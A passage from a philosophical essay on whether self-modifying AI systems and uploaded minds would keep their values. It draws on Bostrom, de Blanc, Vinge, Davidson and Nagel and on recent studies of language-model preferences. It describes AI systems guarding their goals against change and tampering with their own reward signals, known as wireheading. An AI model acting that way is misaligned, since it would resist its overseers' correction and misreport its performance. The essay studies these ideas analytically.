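He thinks that for software, keeping its goals is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine has little reason to care which copy keeps running. The grid system would let a better machine with the same goal replace it, but the bus driver would probably not let a better man replace him, even one who loved his family just as much.

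### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that the agent has a definite goal. A woman who wants to be a great violinist but also wants a quiet life has no single scale on which to score her possible future selves. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) predicts that self-improving systems would resolve such conflicts by adopting a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A machine that wanted to play both chess and checkers would have to decide how much a game of each was worth. But its original goals may not determine those values. Two copies of the violinist could settle the same conflict differently, one mostly in favour of music and the other of quiet, and each would then protect the result. Some of the values a mind protects might therefore be fairly arbitrary.

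The agent also has to foresee what an edit will do. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child. She may not like children but may predict that she will come to love this one for its own sake. People are bad at such predictions, and a mind that misjudged an edit could accept one it would otherwise have refused.

Finally, the agent must care about something in the world, not just about getting what it wants. If the grid system cared only about its own satisfaction, it would go by the last column of the table and accept the new goal, because 100 is more than 95. A being like this would swap a difficult want for an easier one, ideally one that is already satisfied.

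### Rewiring oneself for reward

A machine's builders might design it to seek a high reward signal, a number that goes up when the machine does well. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, objects that the number only stands in for what the builders want to happen, and that the machine may tamper with whatever produces it. If the grid system's only goal were a reading of fifty on its frequency meter, it could jam the needle there and let the actual frequency drift. People call this "wireheading", after the idea of running a wire into the pleasure centres of a brain.

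A wireheaded machine would still have one value, and might keep acting on it. Bostrom points out that a machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could check its count forever if it had nothing better to do. Similarly, a machine that wanted its reward reading to stay high for as long as possible would have to guard its power supply. A machine could stop acting once its reading was high only if it cared about nothing beyond the present moment.

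The forum post *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* argues that satisfying a reward function need not be worth anything. Its example is an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". Presumably nobody minds which way the switch points. The example is convincing for a switch, which feels nothing, but an upload in permanent bliss would at least feel something.

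De Blanc notes that people and other animals rely partly on rewards of this kind. If the violinist cares about actually playing, she has a reason not to turn her pleasure up to the maximum, because she would then stop playing. The cook who refuses the pill has much the same reason. But the violinist also likes pleasure, so she might still turn it up a little on a bad evening.

### Goals that turn out to be about nothing

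Learning more about the world can also undo a goal. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a machine whose makers tell it to get as many human souls into heaven as possible. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of the human mind and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to other goals, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

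De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. In his milder example, an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then learns from quantum physics that atoms are not clearly defined objects, and it no longer knows exactly what it is supposed to control.

He suggests translating the old goal into the new model, and tested this on a very simple case. A robot believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program looked for the matching between the two corridors that made their predictions about moves and sights agree as closely as possible. It matched the ends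 with the ends, the second place with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle place matched the old second and third with a probability of about one half each. The value of a new place is then

new value = sum of (probability of each match × value of the old place).

This gives the right end a value of 1 and every other place 0, so the robot goes to the right end, as most people would expect. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the fourth of the five would be worth 1 and the middle about a half. De Blanc offered the method only as a starting point, and it needs far too much computing for large models.

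The corridor is an easy case because it still has a right end, whereas nothing in the machine's new picture of humans corresponds to a soul. Even so, the machine might still have a goal. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in a million that souls exist. If they don't, all its possible actions score the same, so its decisions depend entirely on the remote possibility that they do, and it goes on encouraging church attendance. It would lose all reason to choose one action over another only if it were completely certain that souls don't exist.

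Human values seem to survive such discoveries rather well. Biologists once believed that a vital force distinguished living things from dead ones. When they gave up the idea, parents did not stop caring whether their children were alive, because their attachment to their children did not depend on it. A being with many particular attachments is probably less likely to lose its values this way than one with a single grand goal.

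Tegmark adds that a machine that understood itself might subvert the goal its makers gave it. He says people do the same to their genes when they use contraceptives. On his account, evolution led people to have descendants by giving them rough substitutes for that goal, such as a desire for sex and a taste for sweet food, and people care only about the substitutes. If so, a couple who use contraception have not given up a value, since they never valued spreading their genes. The comparison suggests that training could give the grid system a rough substitute for the goal its makers had in mind. The system would then have reason to protect the substitute, which would be a problem for its makers rather than for the system.

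### Drift through small edits

A mind that would refuse to give up a value all at once might still lose it gradually. Suppose that every year the violinist can have an edit that makes her 3% quicker at composing but slightly less fond of it, so she spends 2% fewer hours on it. Her output rises by about 0.9%, because 1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094. If she wants to produce as much music as possible, she will accept the edit, and will do the same the next year. After a hundred edits she writes about two and a half times as much music as before in 13% of the hours. Each edit served the goal she had, but most of her love of composing is gone. If someone then offers to replace the rest with a passion for gardening, she may see little reason to refuse.

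Bostrom notes that a mind might also delete part of its goals if storing that part took too many resources for how likely it was to be needed. For example, an upload who had met no strangers for a million years might delete her ideas about how to treat guests.

The violinist could protect herself by accepting only edits that her original self would have approved of. But a six-year-old who could enforce such a rule might grow into a woman who cared mainly about sweets and staying up late. Tegmark observes that people often change their goals as they learn more, and that there is no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* takes the gloomier view that a large change in oneself is almost as bad as death, even if the new person is happy, and that lesser changes are small deaths. This view seems too strict for growing up but about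 right for the hundred edits, because the violinist never decided that composing mattered less.

### Concluding that nothing matters

A being might also think the question through and conclude that nothing is really worth wanting. It might still want things, just as a person who reached that conclusion might still want dinner. Thomas Nagel remarked that if nothing matters, then that doesn't matter either. Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, the belief that nothing matters cannot by itself give anyone a reason to delete their desires.

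The conclusion would be more serious for a being whose only goal was to do whatever is *truly* worthwhile. It would be in the same position as the machine that was supposed to save souls. Despite what Hume thought, people sometimes lose heart after reasoning this way. They usually recover, partly because they cannot delete their desires in that mood. An upload could delete hers, so she would be wise to delay any such edit by a year.

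### Peer and his passions

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), an uploaded mind called Peer has arranged for a program to give him a new passion at random intervals. He has spent decades studying the brain, written hundreds of comic operas and proved theorems in group theory, each with complete absorption, before he turns contentedly to carving wooden chair legs.

Peer's behavior is consistent with goal preservation, though at first it seems not to be. His passions change, but he has a lasting wish to be absorbed in something, and the program that changes them serves that wish perfectly. While he is carving, he wants most of all to reach two hundred thousand legs. If he judged by that goal alone, he should disable the program before it gives him a different passion. He knows it will probably interrupt him first, but he does nothing about it because he chooses by his own satisfaction,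 like a grid system that goes by the last column of the table.

Peer certainly values something. He cares about the legs while he is making them, and they give him a reason to get up in the morning. But most people who love their work would be upset to learn that they would soon lose interest in it before finishing it. If a woman could calmly look forward to not caring about her daughter next year, we would doubt that she loved her now. Peer's passions are as strong as anyone's, but he is committed only to the arrangement itself, not to them.

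### Frankfurt on having something to do

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave what amounts to a defence of Peer in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992). People usually suppose that final ends come first and that useful things are useful because they serve them. Frankfurt agreed, but added that final ends are useful too, because without them nobody would have anything worth doing. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

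1. An activity is useful only if it leads to something that one values for its own sake.
2. A being with no final ends therefore has no useful activity.
3. A life without useful activity is empty.
4. So a being has reason to have final ends.

This gives the violinist a good reason not to delete all her desires. She would lose both the things she wants and the activity of pursuing them, which she enjoys. She might also use this reason to choose between goals, since a difficult goal could fill her life better than an easy one.

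If a being already cares about nothing, the ability to edit its desires gives it no reason to start caring. Its life is empty, but it isn't bored and doesn't mind. On an objective list theory, its life may be going badly, but that would not move it to change anything.

A being could therefore delete its last desire easily, but reversing the change would be hard. If Peer's program ever picked "no passion at all", it would have to pick a new passion automatically, because Peer would not ask it to. A being without desires would not maintain its hardware either, and rivals that still wanted things would soon replace it. Such beings might appear occasionally, but they would last only if somebody else looked after them.

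### Whether cleverer minds would agree

If beings that can edit their desires kept some, their intelligence would not guarantee that they all kept the same ones, according to Bostrom's **orthogonality thesis**. The thesis holds that how intelligent a mind is puts hardly any limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant mind and a dull one could in principle have the same final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve any purpose, so a highly intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

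In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers contrasted a Humean view, on which intelligence and values are independent, with a Kantian one, on which reason alone determines how any rational being should act. If the Kantian view is right, sufficiently intelligent machines might come to act morally simply because they reason well.

Bostrom draws on Hume's view of motivation but does not think his argument depends on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, an agent could have a desire strong enough to override them, or a very intelligent agent might never form those beliefs. Bostrom also considers Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday to avoid the slightest pain on a Monday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still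 be excellent at planning, which is the ability that makes a mind powerful.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as intelligence. A rationalist can accept that a superb planner might have counting sand as its goal and still deny that it would be fully rational. The substantive question is whether a mind could become very good at planning without ever asking whether its goals were worth having. People do ask this, and sometimes change their lives because of it. A machine could perhaps understand every human argument about morality to predict what humans will do, just as a bookmaker can understand football fans without supporting a team. It is hard to see what would force such a machine to apply those arguments to its own goals.

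Bostrom's position also has a weak point. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) notes that his replies to critics rely on final goals that are overwhelming and stable over time. If the values of minds that rewrote themselves usually drifted, a mind whose goal was to count sand might stop counting it, but it would not necessarily become moral. To expect every mind to arrive at the same values, we need a reason why they would all drift in the same direction, and the Kantian view provides one only if it is true.

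### What present AI systems prefer

Researchers have begun to measure preferences in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. The larger the model, the better a single ranking predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also agreed more with one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this agreement comes from overlapping training data, though a rationalist might see it as support for their view.

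Mazeika and colleagues also had models rank futures in which one of the models' own preferences had been reversed. Larger models were more likely to rank a reversal low when the preference was strong. This is what we would expect if models tend to preserve their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues stress that it does not show models actively resisting change.

Later work casts doubt on how stable such preferences are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no such task. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where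 the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable. When models compared the versions directly, they ordered them correctly about 97% of the time. But when they compared each version with an unrelated outcome, their preference for it rose without dipping as the versions became more desirable in only 59.5% of cases. Even a small dip counted as a failure, and in most cases the preference did rise overall. Larger models did not do consistently better.

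A preference also may not motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges compared work done for outcomes the model ranked high with work done for outcomes it ranked low, and preferred the former only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

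The best evidence that models have preferences that affect what they do comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They nearly always preferred questions that invited the kind of thing they wrote when left to themselves. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues but not with Ajayi and colleagues, who used a different test. Wang and colleagues doubt that training explains the dislike of tedium, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

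No model in these experiments could edit itself, so the results are little evidence of what a model would keep if it could. But the argument for goal preservation depends on the system having a definite goal, and a model whose rankings shift with its task does not clearly have one. If such a model could rewrite its preferences, the ones it kept might depend on the task it was doing at the time, such as writing a school essay.

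## Whether predictions about a post-singularity world mean anything

Researchers still disagree about how stable a language model's preferences are, even though they can question the model as often as they like. Nobody can question a mind that does not exist yet, so it is natural to suspect that claims about what post-singularity beings would value are guesswork, or even meaningless.

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their most extravagant technology millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to "the unknowable" within decades. Even stories about interplanetary empires seemed to belong to posthumans. Vinge was writing about fiction there, but he also made the claim in general terms. Elon University quotes him as saying that once people make machines smarter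 than any human, "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

### Three readings

People who accept this claim, the unpredictability thesis, could mean any of three things:

- we cannot foresee the details of that world;
- we cannot assign useful probabilities to claims about it, so no claim is better supported than its denial;
- claims about it have no content, so they are neither true nor false.

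Being unable to foresee the details of a post-singularity world does not rule out useful predictions about it. An insurer does not know which of a million drivers will crash next year, but can predict quite closely how many will.

Claims about a post-singularity world could still have content even if we couldn't assign them useful probabilities. Take the claim that the last dinosaur to die was female. Nobody can do much better than even odds on it, and probably nobody ever will, but everyone understands what would make it true. People have to understand a claim before they can tell that they have no idea how likely it is. The claim that someone will be playing the violin in ten thousand years is no harder to understand than the one about the dinosaur.

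Some claims about the future might lack content for a different reason. Suppose someone predicts that exactly nine billion people will live on Mars. If the minds there merge and divide every few minutes, there may be no correct number. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed changes of this kind in an email debate that included Vinge, who expected very large distributed minds to do "weird things" to the notion of a lasting identity. This is a problem for claims that count or name individuals, but not for the claim that something on Mars is in pain.

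### The discussion of 1998

After the written comments and Vinge's replies, the discussion that Hanson edited ended with two weeks of open debate about Vinge's idea on the Extropians mailing list in September. Vinge noticed that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that machines could reach human intelligence, while the commentators mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

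Bostrom pointed out that this is a strong claim, because it means we cannot know anything about the later world, not just that we know very little. He argued that if it were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell what their actions would lead to.

This does not prove the thesis false, since the truth may be discouraging. But nobody can consistently believe it and work for a good outcome. Vinge himself had written in 1993 that people are free to set the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche, although the right push might not be obvious. Choosing a push takes very little knowledge. If more careful testing would raise the chance of a decent outcome from 50% to 51%, that is a reason to test, even for someone who could not describe a decent outcome in detail.

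The physicist Michael Nielsen said that prediction only requires treating some possible futures as more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely.

Nielsen suggested starting with what physics excludes. According to relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, so it is very likely that no mind will ever do it. People may also discover limits without new physics. In 1982, for example, researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.

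Computer science sets limits too. One example from Nielsen is working out what an enormous circuit will do from only a short description of it, which no ordinary computer can do efficiently. If the work doubles each time the description gets one digit longer, a computer a million times as fast can handle descriptions only about twenty digits longer. Vinge had suggested that any goal humans could state and measure might be attainable after the singularity, but he conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that were not.

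Nielsen admitted that these limits were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future societies. The method helps even less with values, because no law of physics prevents a mind from loving or hating anything.

Anders Sandberg complained that many discussions ended with someone announcing that nobody can predict anything about the post-singularity world, just as some religious believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. Hanson quoted this and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others to stop analysing the subject. Vinge did not, but he said that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds himself. He added that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

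On the mailing list, Mitchell Porter joked that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. Someone who believed that no claim about the future was better supported than its denial would have no better way to predict it.

Hal Finney made a more serious argument in the same debate, in reply to the common claim that we would understand posthumans no better than insects understand us. He said that insects do predict some human behaviour, at the level that matters to them. A butterfly avoids large animals, which helps it escape humans who try to catch it. Fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with people. Similarly, we might predict some simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. But the comparison is less reassuring than Finney made it sound, because insects also fly into windows and circle porch lamps.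 Their instincts work only where humans resemble the things those instincts evolved to deal with, and an insect can't tell where that is.

### What Vinge still claimed

In his replies, Vinge was left with what he called a "mild form" of his claim, that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and be less knowable. Intuitively, he still favoured the strong form, but he said he had no "killer argument" for it. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also come to find a tamer picture more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might not be much deeper than a human's, but would draw on a huge amount of unconscious processing. From the outside, such a mind might seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

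Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. He thought the main remaining disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that they cannot easily imagine what their descendants will be like in a billion years, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman minds.

This narrower claim is quite plausible. It gives us reason to distrust detailed pictures of the later world, but not to think that all of them are equally likely.

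### Bostrom's track hypothesis

Bostrom also suggested how one might predict the later world. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent minds will have technology powerful enough to make the world fit their values.
2. Humans will create these minds, or become them, and so can influence what they value.
3. Unless someone makes a serious mistake, the minds will have their creators' values and will keep the most basic ones.
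4. To predict where the world will end up, we therefore need to know what the most influential people value when the first superintelligence is built.

Bostrom called this the **track hypothesis**. Each value that those people might plausibly hold is like a railway track, and a world that starts along it ends in the state that contains as much of that value as possible. If they cared only about pleasure, their successors would gradually rearrange all the matter they could reach to produce pleasure. People today might be unable to work out what such a universe would look like or imagine how it would feel to live there. In that respect, he thought, posthumans might baffle us as thoroughly as humans baffle goldfish, but they could still be predictable in many other ways.

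The hypothesis is attractive because it turns a question about the distant future into one about people who may already be alive. But it holds only if the founders have definite values, they pass them on, the values last, and no rival with other values takes over. If each of these conditions had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 24%. Bostrom treated a failure to pass values on as an accident, but it might be the usual result if training gives artificial minds only rough substitutes for what their makers wanted.

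Eliezer Yudkowsky, another commentator, thought that superintelligent minds would be better than humans at working out what was truly good and more likely to be motivated by it. He therefore thought it would be a mistake to build arbitrary goals into them. He recognised that his view assumed moral questions have true answers. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both expected immensely powerful minds, but they predicted different worlds because they disagreed about what those minds would want.

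### Predicting who will win at chess

Yudkowsky later used chess to explain how someone can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. Suppose a grandmaster plays a club player whose rating is 800 points lower. The standard formula for the stronger player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the difference in ratings. Here it comes to 0.99, so, leaving draws aside, the grandmaster should win about 99 games in 100. A spectator can be confident of this and still have no idea how the game will go. Even if he guessed each of the grandmaster's moves correctly half the time, his chance of guessing forty in a row would be about one in a trillion. If he could predict every move, he would be at least as good a player himself.

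He does need to know what the grandmaster is trying to do, however. If the opponent is the grandmaster's small daughter, who has never beaten him, he may be trying to lose. Suppose that he can lose as reliably as he can win, and that q is the probability that he wants to win. The probability that he does win is then

0.99q + 0.01(1 − q).

If q is 1, this is 99%. If q is one half, it is 50%, however good a player he is. His skill helps the spectator predict the result only if the spectator has some idea of his aim.

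The same is true outside chess. A leaf goes where the wind takes it, but to predict where a bus will go, we are better off knowing the driver's destination. A mind with very powerful technology would be more like the bus. Fewer obstacles would keep it from getting what it wanted, so its values would matter more to the outcome than a human's do. If we knew nothing about those values, we would know very little about the world it made.

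Some predictions require less information about aims. A grandmaster will turn up for the game whether he wants to win or lose. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Matter and energy are useful for almost any large project, so this might happen whatever the project was. But a superintelligence with modest wants might not expand, so the prediction still depends on an assumption about values.

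### Mapping values without forecasting them

One way to study future values is to work out what they could be, without predicting what they will be. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes doing this systematically, by mapping the axiologies (views about what is good and bad) that humans and posthumans might hold and the ways they might move from one to another. He observes that people who write about the future often imagine enormous changes in technology but hardly any in values.

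Danaher divides an axiology into four parts: a list of goods and bads, a view about who counts morally, a ranking, and an attitude towards the goods, such as trying to maximise or protect them. An axiology can change when people add or remove a good, widen or narrow the circle of those who count, or rank things differently. For example, as religion lost influence in industrial societies, many people stopped thinking sex before marriage was bad. New arguments or new material conditions can cause such changes. He thinks it is probably no accident that slavery was legally abolished after industrialisation had begun, since machines reduced some of the demand for slave labour.

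The map of possible axiologies would be enormous. Danaher gives ten examples of goods, from pleasure to food, and those alone can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders. Combining each order with one of his six examples of who or what might count morally gives nearly 22 million axiologies. Many are silly, such as one of Danaher's examples, in which the only good is the pleasure people get from scratching their knees.

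A critic might say that people cannot imagine moral outlooks very different from their own. Danaher replies that historians can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, without believing in it themselves. This is a good reply about outlooks that humans have held, but historians of phlogiston can read what the chemists wrote, and there are no posthuman writings to study yet.

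Imagining several futures can also help people see what to watch for. Vinge pictured an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity had obviously never been possible. He thought the most likely explanation was that software projects had kept collapsing as they grew, so he concluded that people should watch how very large systems are built. If builders kept designing them step by step, the singularity would probably not come, but if they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, it probably would. Neural networks, which learn from examples, are closer to the methods from biology. In September 1998, Vinge ranked a very sudden transition first and no singularity second, though he admitted it was foolish to bet.

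### Which possibilities are realistic

Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, offers a way to decide which parts of Danaher's map deserve attention. A change in values is a **realistic possibility** if it passes two tests:

- nothing we know rules it out;
- something we know supports it, such as a mechanism we understand or a similar change in the past.

A prediction that future beings will value only the scratching of knees is not meaningful, because nothing we know supports it, even though nothing strictly rules it out. We have more reason to take seriously a prediction that a rich society will no longer admire hard work, since people have stopped moralising about something before. Hopster points out that chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the West since the 1960s. An artificial mind that cares about a steady current for its own sake has no precedent, but predicting one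 might still be meaningful because engineers can describe how training could produce it.

Hopster also thinks that Danaher relies too much on a fixed list of goods. Sustainability became a clearly stated and widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and it does not seem to reduce to anything on Danaher's list. This is a fair criticism, but Hopster's own test has a similar limitation. Someone applying it in 1500 would have had little reason to expect sustainability to become a common value. Failing the test means only that nobody yet has a reason to expect a possibility, which may still come about. Hopster partly allows for this by tying the test to a date, since a remote possibility can become a near one as the world changes.

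He recommends that people who want to influence the future concentrate on realistic possibilities that would be especially harmful, much as climate scientists do when they cannot say how likely each outcome is. This partly answers Bostrom's worry about steering, because people who know about some of the dangers ahead can try to avoid them without being able to predict the rest of the future.

Researchers have recently begun to work on such maps together. At a workshop in Vancouver in July 2025, they asked whether there are any good "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", meaning stable conditions that a civilisation could settle into after machines can do whatever people can. Carlsmith spoke there about whether good values can survive competition, and Millidge gave his talk on the same subject at a second workshop that December. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of the organisers,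 remarked on the lack of plausible good trajectories. A trajectory has to include believable steps from the present, so it is much harder to supply than a description of a pleasant world. The lack might mean that good outcomes are unlikely, that few people have looked for them, or that bad outcomes are easier to describe because a single failure can be enough to cause one.

### Five claims

Claims about a post-singularity world can be supported to very different degrees.

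| Claim | Support | Main reason | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No being will send a message faster than light | Very strong | Well-tested physics | A basic error in that physics |
| Unmodified humans will still care what others think of them | Strong | They would have the psychology that people have now | An upbringing unlike any so far |
| Some superhuman minds will spread through space | Moderate | Most large projects need matter and energy | Modest wants, or an authority that forbids it |
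| The founders' values will decide where the world settles | Weak | The track hypothesis | Failed training, drift or competition |
| The most powerful minds in a million years will enjoy music | Almost none | No known mechanism would preserve or recreate the taste for so long | Almost anything |

The claim about unmodified humans is better supported than it might seem, because we can already study such people. Applying it to uploads would be much riskier, because they could switch off their concern for other people's opinions.

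The claim about space needs only some minds to want to expand. If there were a thousand independent minds and each had a 1% chance of wanting to, at least one almost certainly would. But the minds might not be independent. If they all came from the same design, or all obeyed one authority, there might be only one decision, and the chance would still be 1%.

The claim about music is meaningful, and nothing we know rules it out. The violinist might still be playing, or minds with no human ancestors might have discovered something like music for themselves. Someone who confidently predicts that music will be long forgotten by then has no better evidence.

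## Whether we could recognise the values of minds unlike ours

If minds a million years from now did enjoy something like music, a person who met them might not notice. Vinge thought this kind of difficulty could be severe, and compared humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans. A goldfish can live for years beside a family's piano without knowing that anyone cares about the sounds, and no one could explain it to the fish.

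In the 1998 email debate between Finney and colleagues, Vinge wrote that the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, adding "or a goldfish" in brackets with a smiley. Which animal he meant matters a lot, because a chimpanzee can tell that its keeper is angry or wants the banana, though it will never know why she is studying for a law degree.

### What language can and cannot carry

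Hanson replied that minds do not fall on a single scale of intelligence, where each is baffled by any mind far above it. He thought goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans have a general language that can express an enormous range of claims, including claims about minds much more capable than their own. He allowed that the best account of some future minds might need concepts nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us.

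A very complicated value would test this. Suppose a mind's standard for good work takes ten billion words to state. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 5.3 billion words in 60 years, a little over half of the standard.

Hanson pointed out that groups of people already understand things that no single person does. A hundred readers could divide up the ten billion words and finish in a little over three years of full-time work. Together they could check whether a piece of work met the standard, but none of them would know what the mind saw in it. Similarly, a hundred people who had each learned one page of a symphony could catch every wrong note without any of them knowing how the whole piece sounded.

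The real obstacle is how little we might have in common with a posthuman mind, not the length of a full description of its values. Nobody could fully state what the cook counts as a good dinner either, but her guests learned it well enough from examples because they have tongues and stomachs like hers. Much of what people tell one another about their values depends on such similarities.

Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, made a related point. He did not suppose that posthumans would have concepts that no finite sentence of ours could express. He thought we might simply lack the brainpower to understand their concerns intuitively, just as nobody can picture a sphere in 200 dimensions. (Mathematicians can still calculate its volume, so there is a good deal one can know about a thing without being able to picture it.)

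Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, gives a small-scale example of the same gap. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate on the board. The child knows every word they use but cannot follow the explanation and never will. Hanson may therefore be right that human language can express posthuman values, but it doesn't follow that any human could understand them.

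### Davidson on interpretation

An argument from the philosophy of language suggests that no mind's values could be completely alien. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that the idea of speakers whose language nobody could translate into ours makes no sense.

Davidson's argument starts from how people interpret one another. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands.) She may have mistaken one boat for the other, but if she has good eyesight and a clear view, she more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You work out what she means by assuming she is right about what she can see.

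Davidson was writing about beliefs, and mentioned wishes and intentions only in passing. If we extend his argument to values, it goes roughly like this:

1. To treat something as having beliefs and desires, we have to interpret what it says and does.
2. We cannot tell what it means or wants without knowing what it believes, and we cannot tell what it believes without knowing what it means.
3. We can get started only by assuming that it is mostly right by our lights, both in what it believes and in what it wants.
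4. If no interpretation makes it mostly right, we have no grounds for saying that it has beliefs or desires at all.
5. We could therefore never find a being whose values were wholly alien to ours.

Philosophers call the assumption in the third step the principle of charity. Davidson considered it a necessity rather than a kindness, writing that "charity is forced on us" if we want to understand others. The principle leaves room for disagreement and for mistakes we can explain, but only against a background of agreement.

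The third step is much more plausible for beliefs than for values. The grid system has true beliefs about coal, cables and the weather, and plenty of ordinary wants, such as for fuel to arrive on time and storms to miss the power lines. An engineer could interpret nearly everything it does, even though its one final value, a steady current, has no human counterpart. A follower of Davidson might reply that if the system could say nothing about what was good about a steady current, it would have a fault and not a value. But people can't always say what is good about the things they love either. So Davidson gives us reason to expect that any mind we could interpret would share many of our beliefs and *instrumental* wants, but his argument puts little limit on its final values.

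People might hope to reach stranger minds through go-betweens. The former bus driver could talk to the uploaded violinist, who could talk to a faster upload, and so on up to a mind the driver could never talk to directly. Davidson considered a similar chain, in which we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that a Saturnian was translating at all, since even if she told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood her.

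This doubt is reasonable, but the driver could test it by asking the violinist what the distant mind would do next and seeing whether she was right. A long chain would still lose a lot. If each of twenty go-betweens passed on 95% of what they heard, only about 36% of the original would reach him.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Davidson's conclusion is about what we could judge, so one might object that beings with wholly alien values could exist whether or not we could recognise them. Davidson tried to block this objection by arguing that we cannot understand truth apart from translation. To say when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true, we have to translate it and say that it is true if and only if snow is white. If he is right, nobody really understands the suggestion that a language might be full of truths that we could never translate.

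The philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected this in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He considered people who will always have the mental age of a nine-year-old. They can never understand many truths of mathematics, and if one of them denied that such truths existed, he would be wrong. There could also be beings as far above us as we are above these people, and we would make the same mistake if we denied that those beings could know anything beyond our grasp. A review of the book in the New York Review of Books similarly suggested that, just as a dog cannot understand calculus, we may be unable to grasp the concepts that a more advanced physics would need.

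Edward seems right that Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in such things but never answers Davidson's argument about truth and translation. But Edward's chess example allows both Nagel and Davidson to be mostly right. Superior beings might make true statements that we could translate word for word but never understand, as the child never understands the checkmate.

Nagel's example also leaves room for recognising a value without fully understanding it. Suppose that one of his permanent nine-year-olds sees a widow reread a bitter letter from her husband each year on the anniversary of his death. The child may never understand why she keeps it. But he can see that it matters to her and that this has something to do with missing her husband, and he knows what it is like to miss someone. He therefore recognises her value in outline, which a goldfish could not do.

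Perhaps we could fill in the outline gradually. In a lecture available online (Tanner Lectures, 2024), Nagel described how people come to understand the world more objectively. They step back from their present view and form a new one that includes the old view and its relation to the world, and can then repeat the process. But Thomas, in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, explains that Nagel doubted whether we could reach every later conception of the world this way. We might be unable to understand some of them without first going through all the ones in between.

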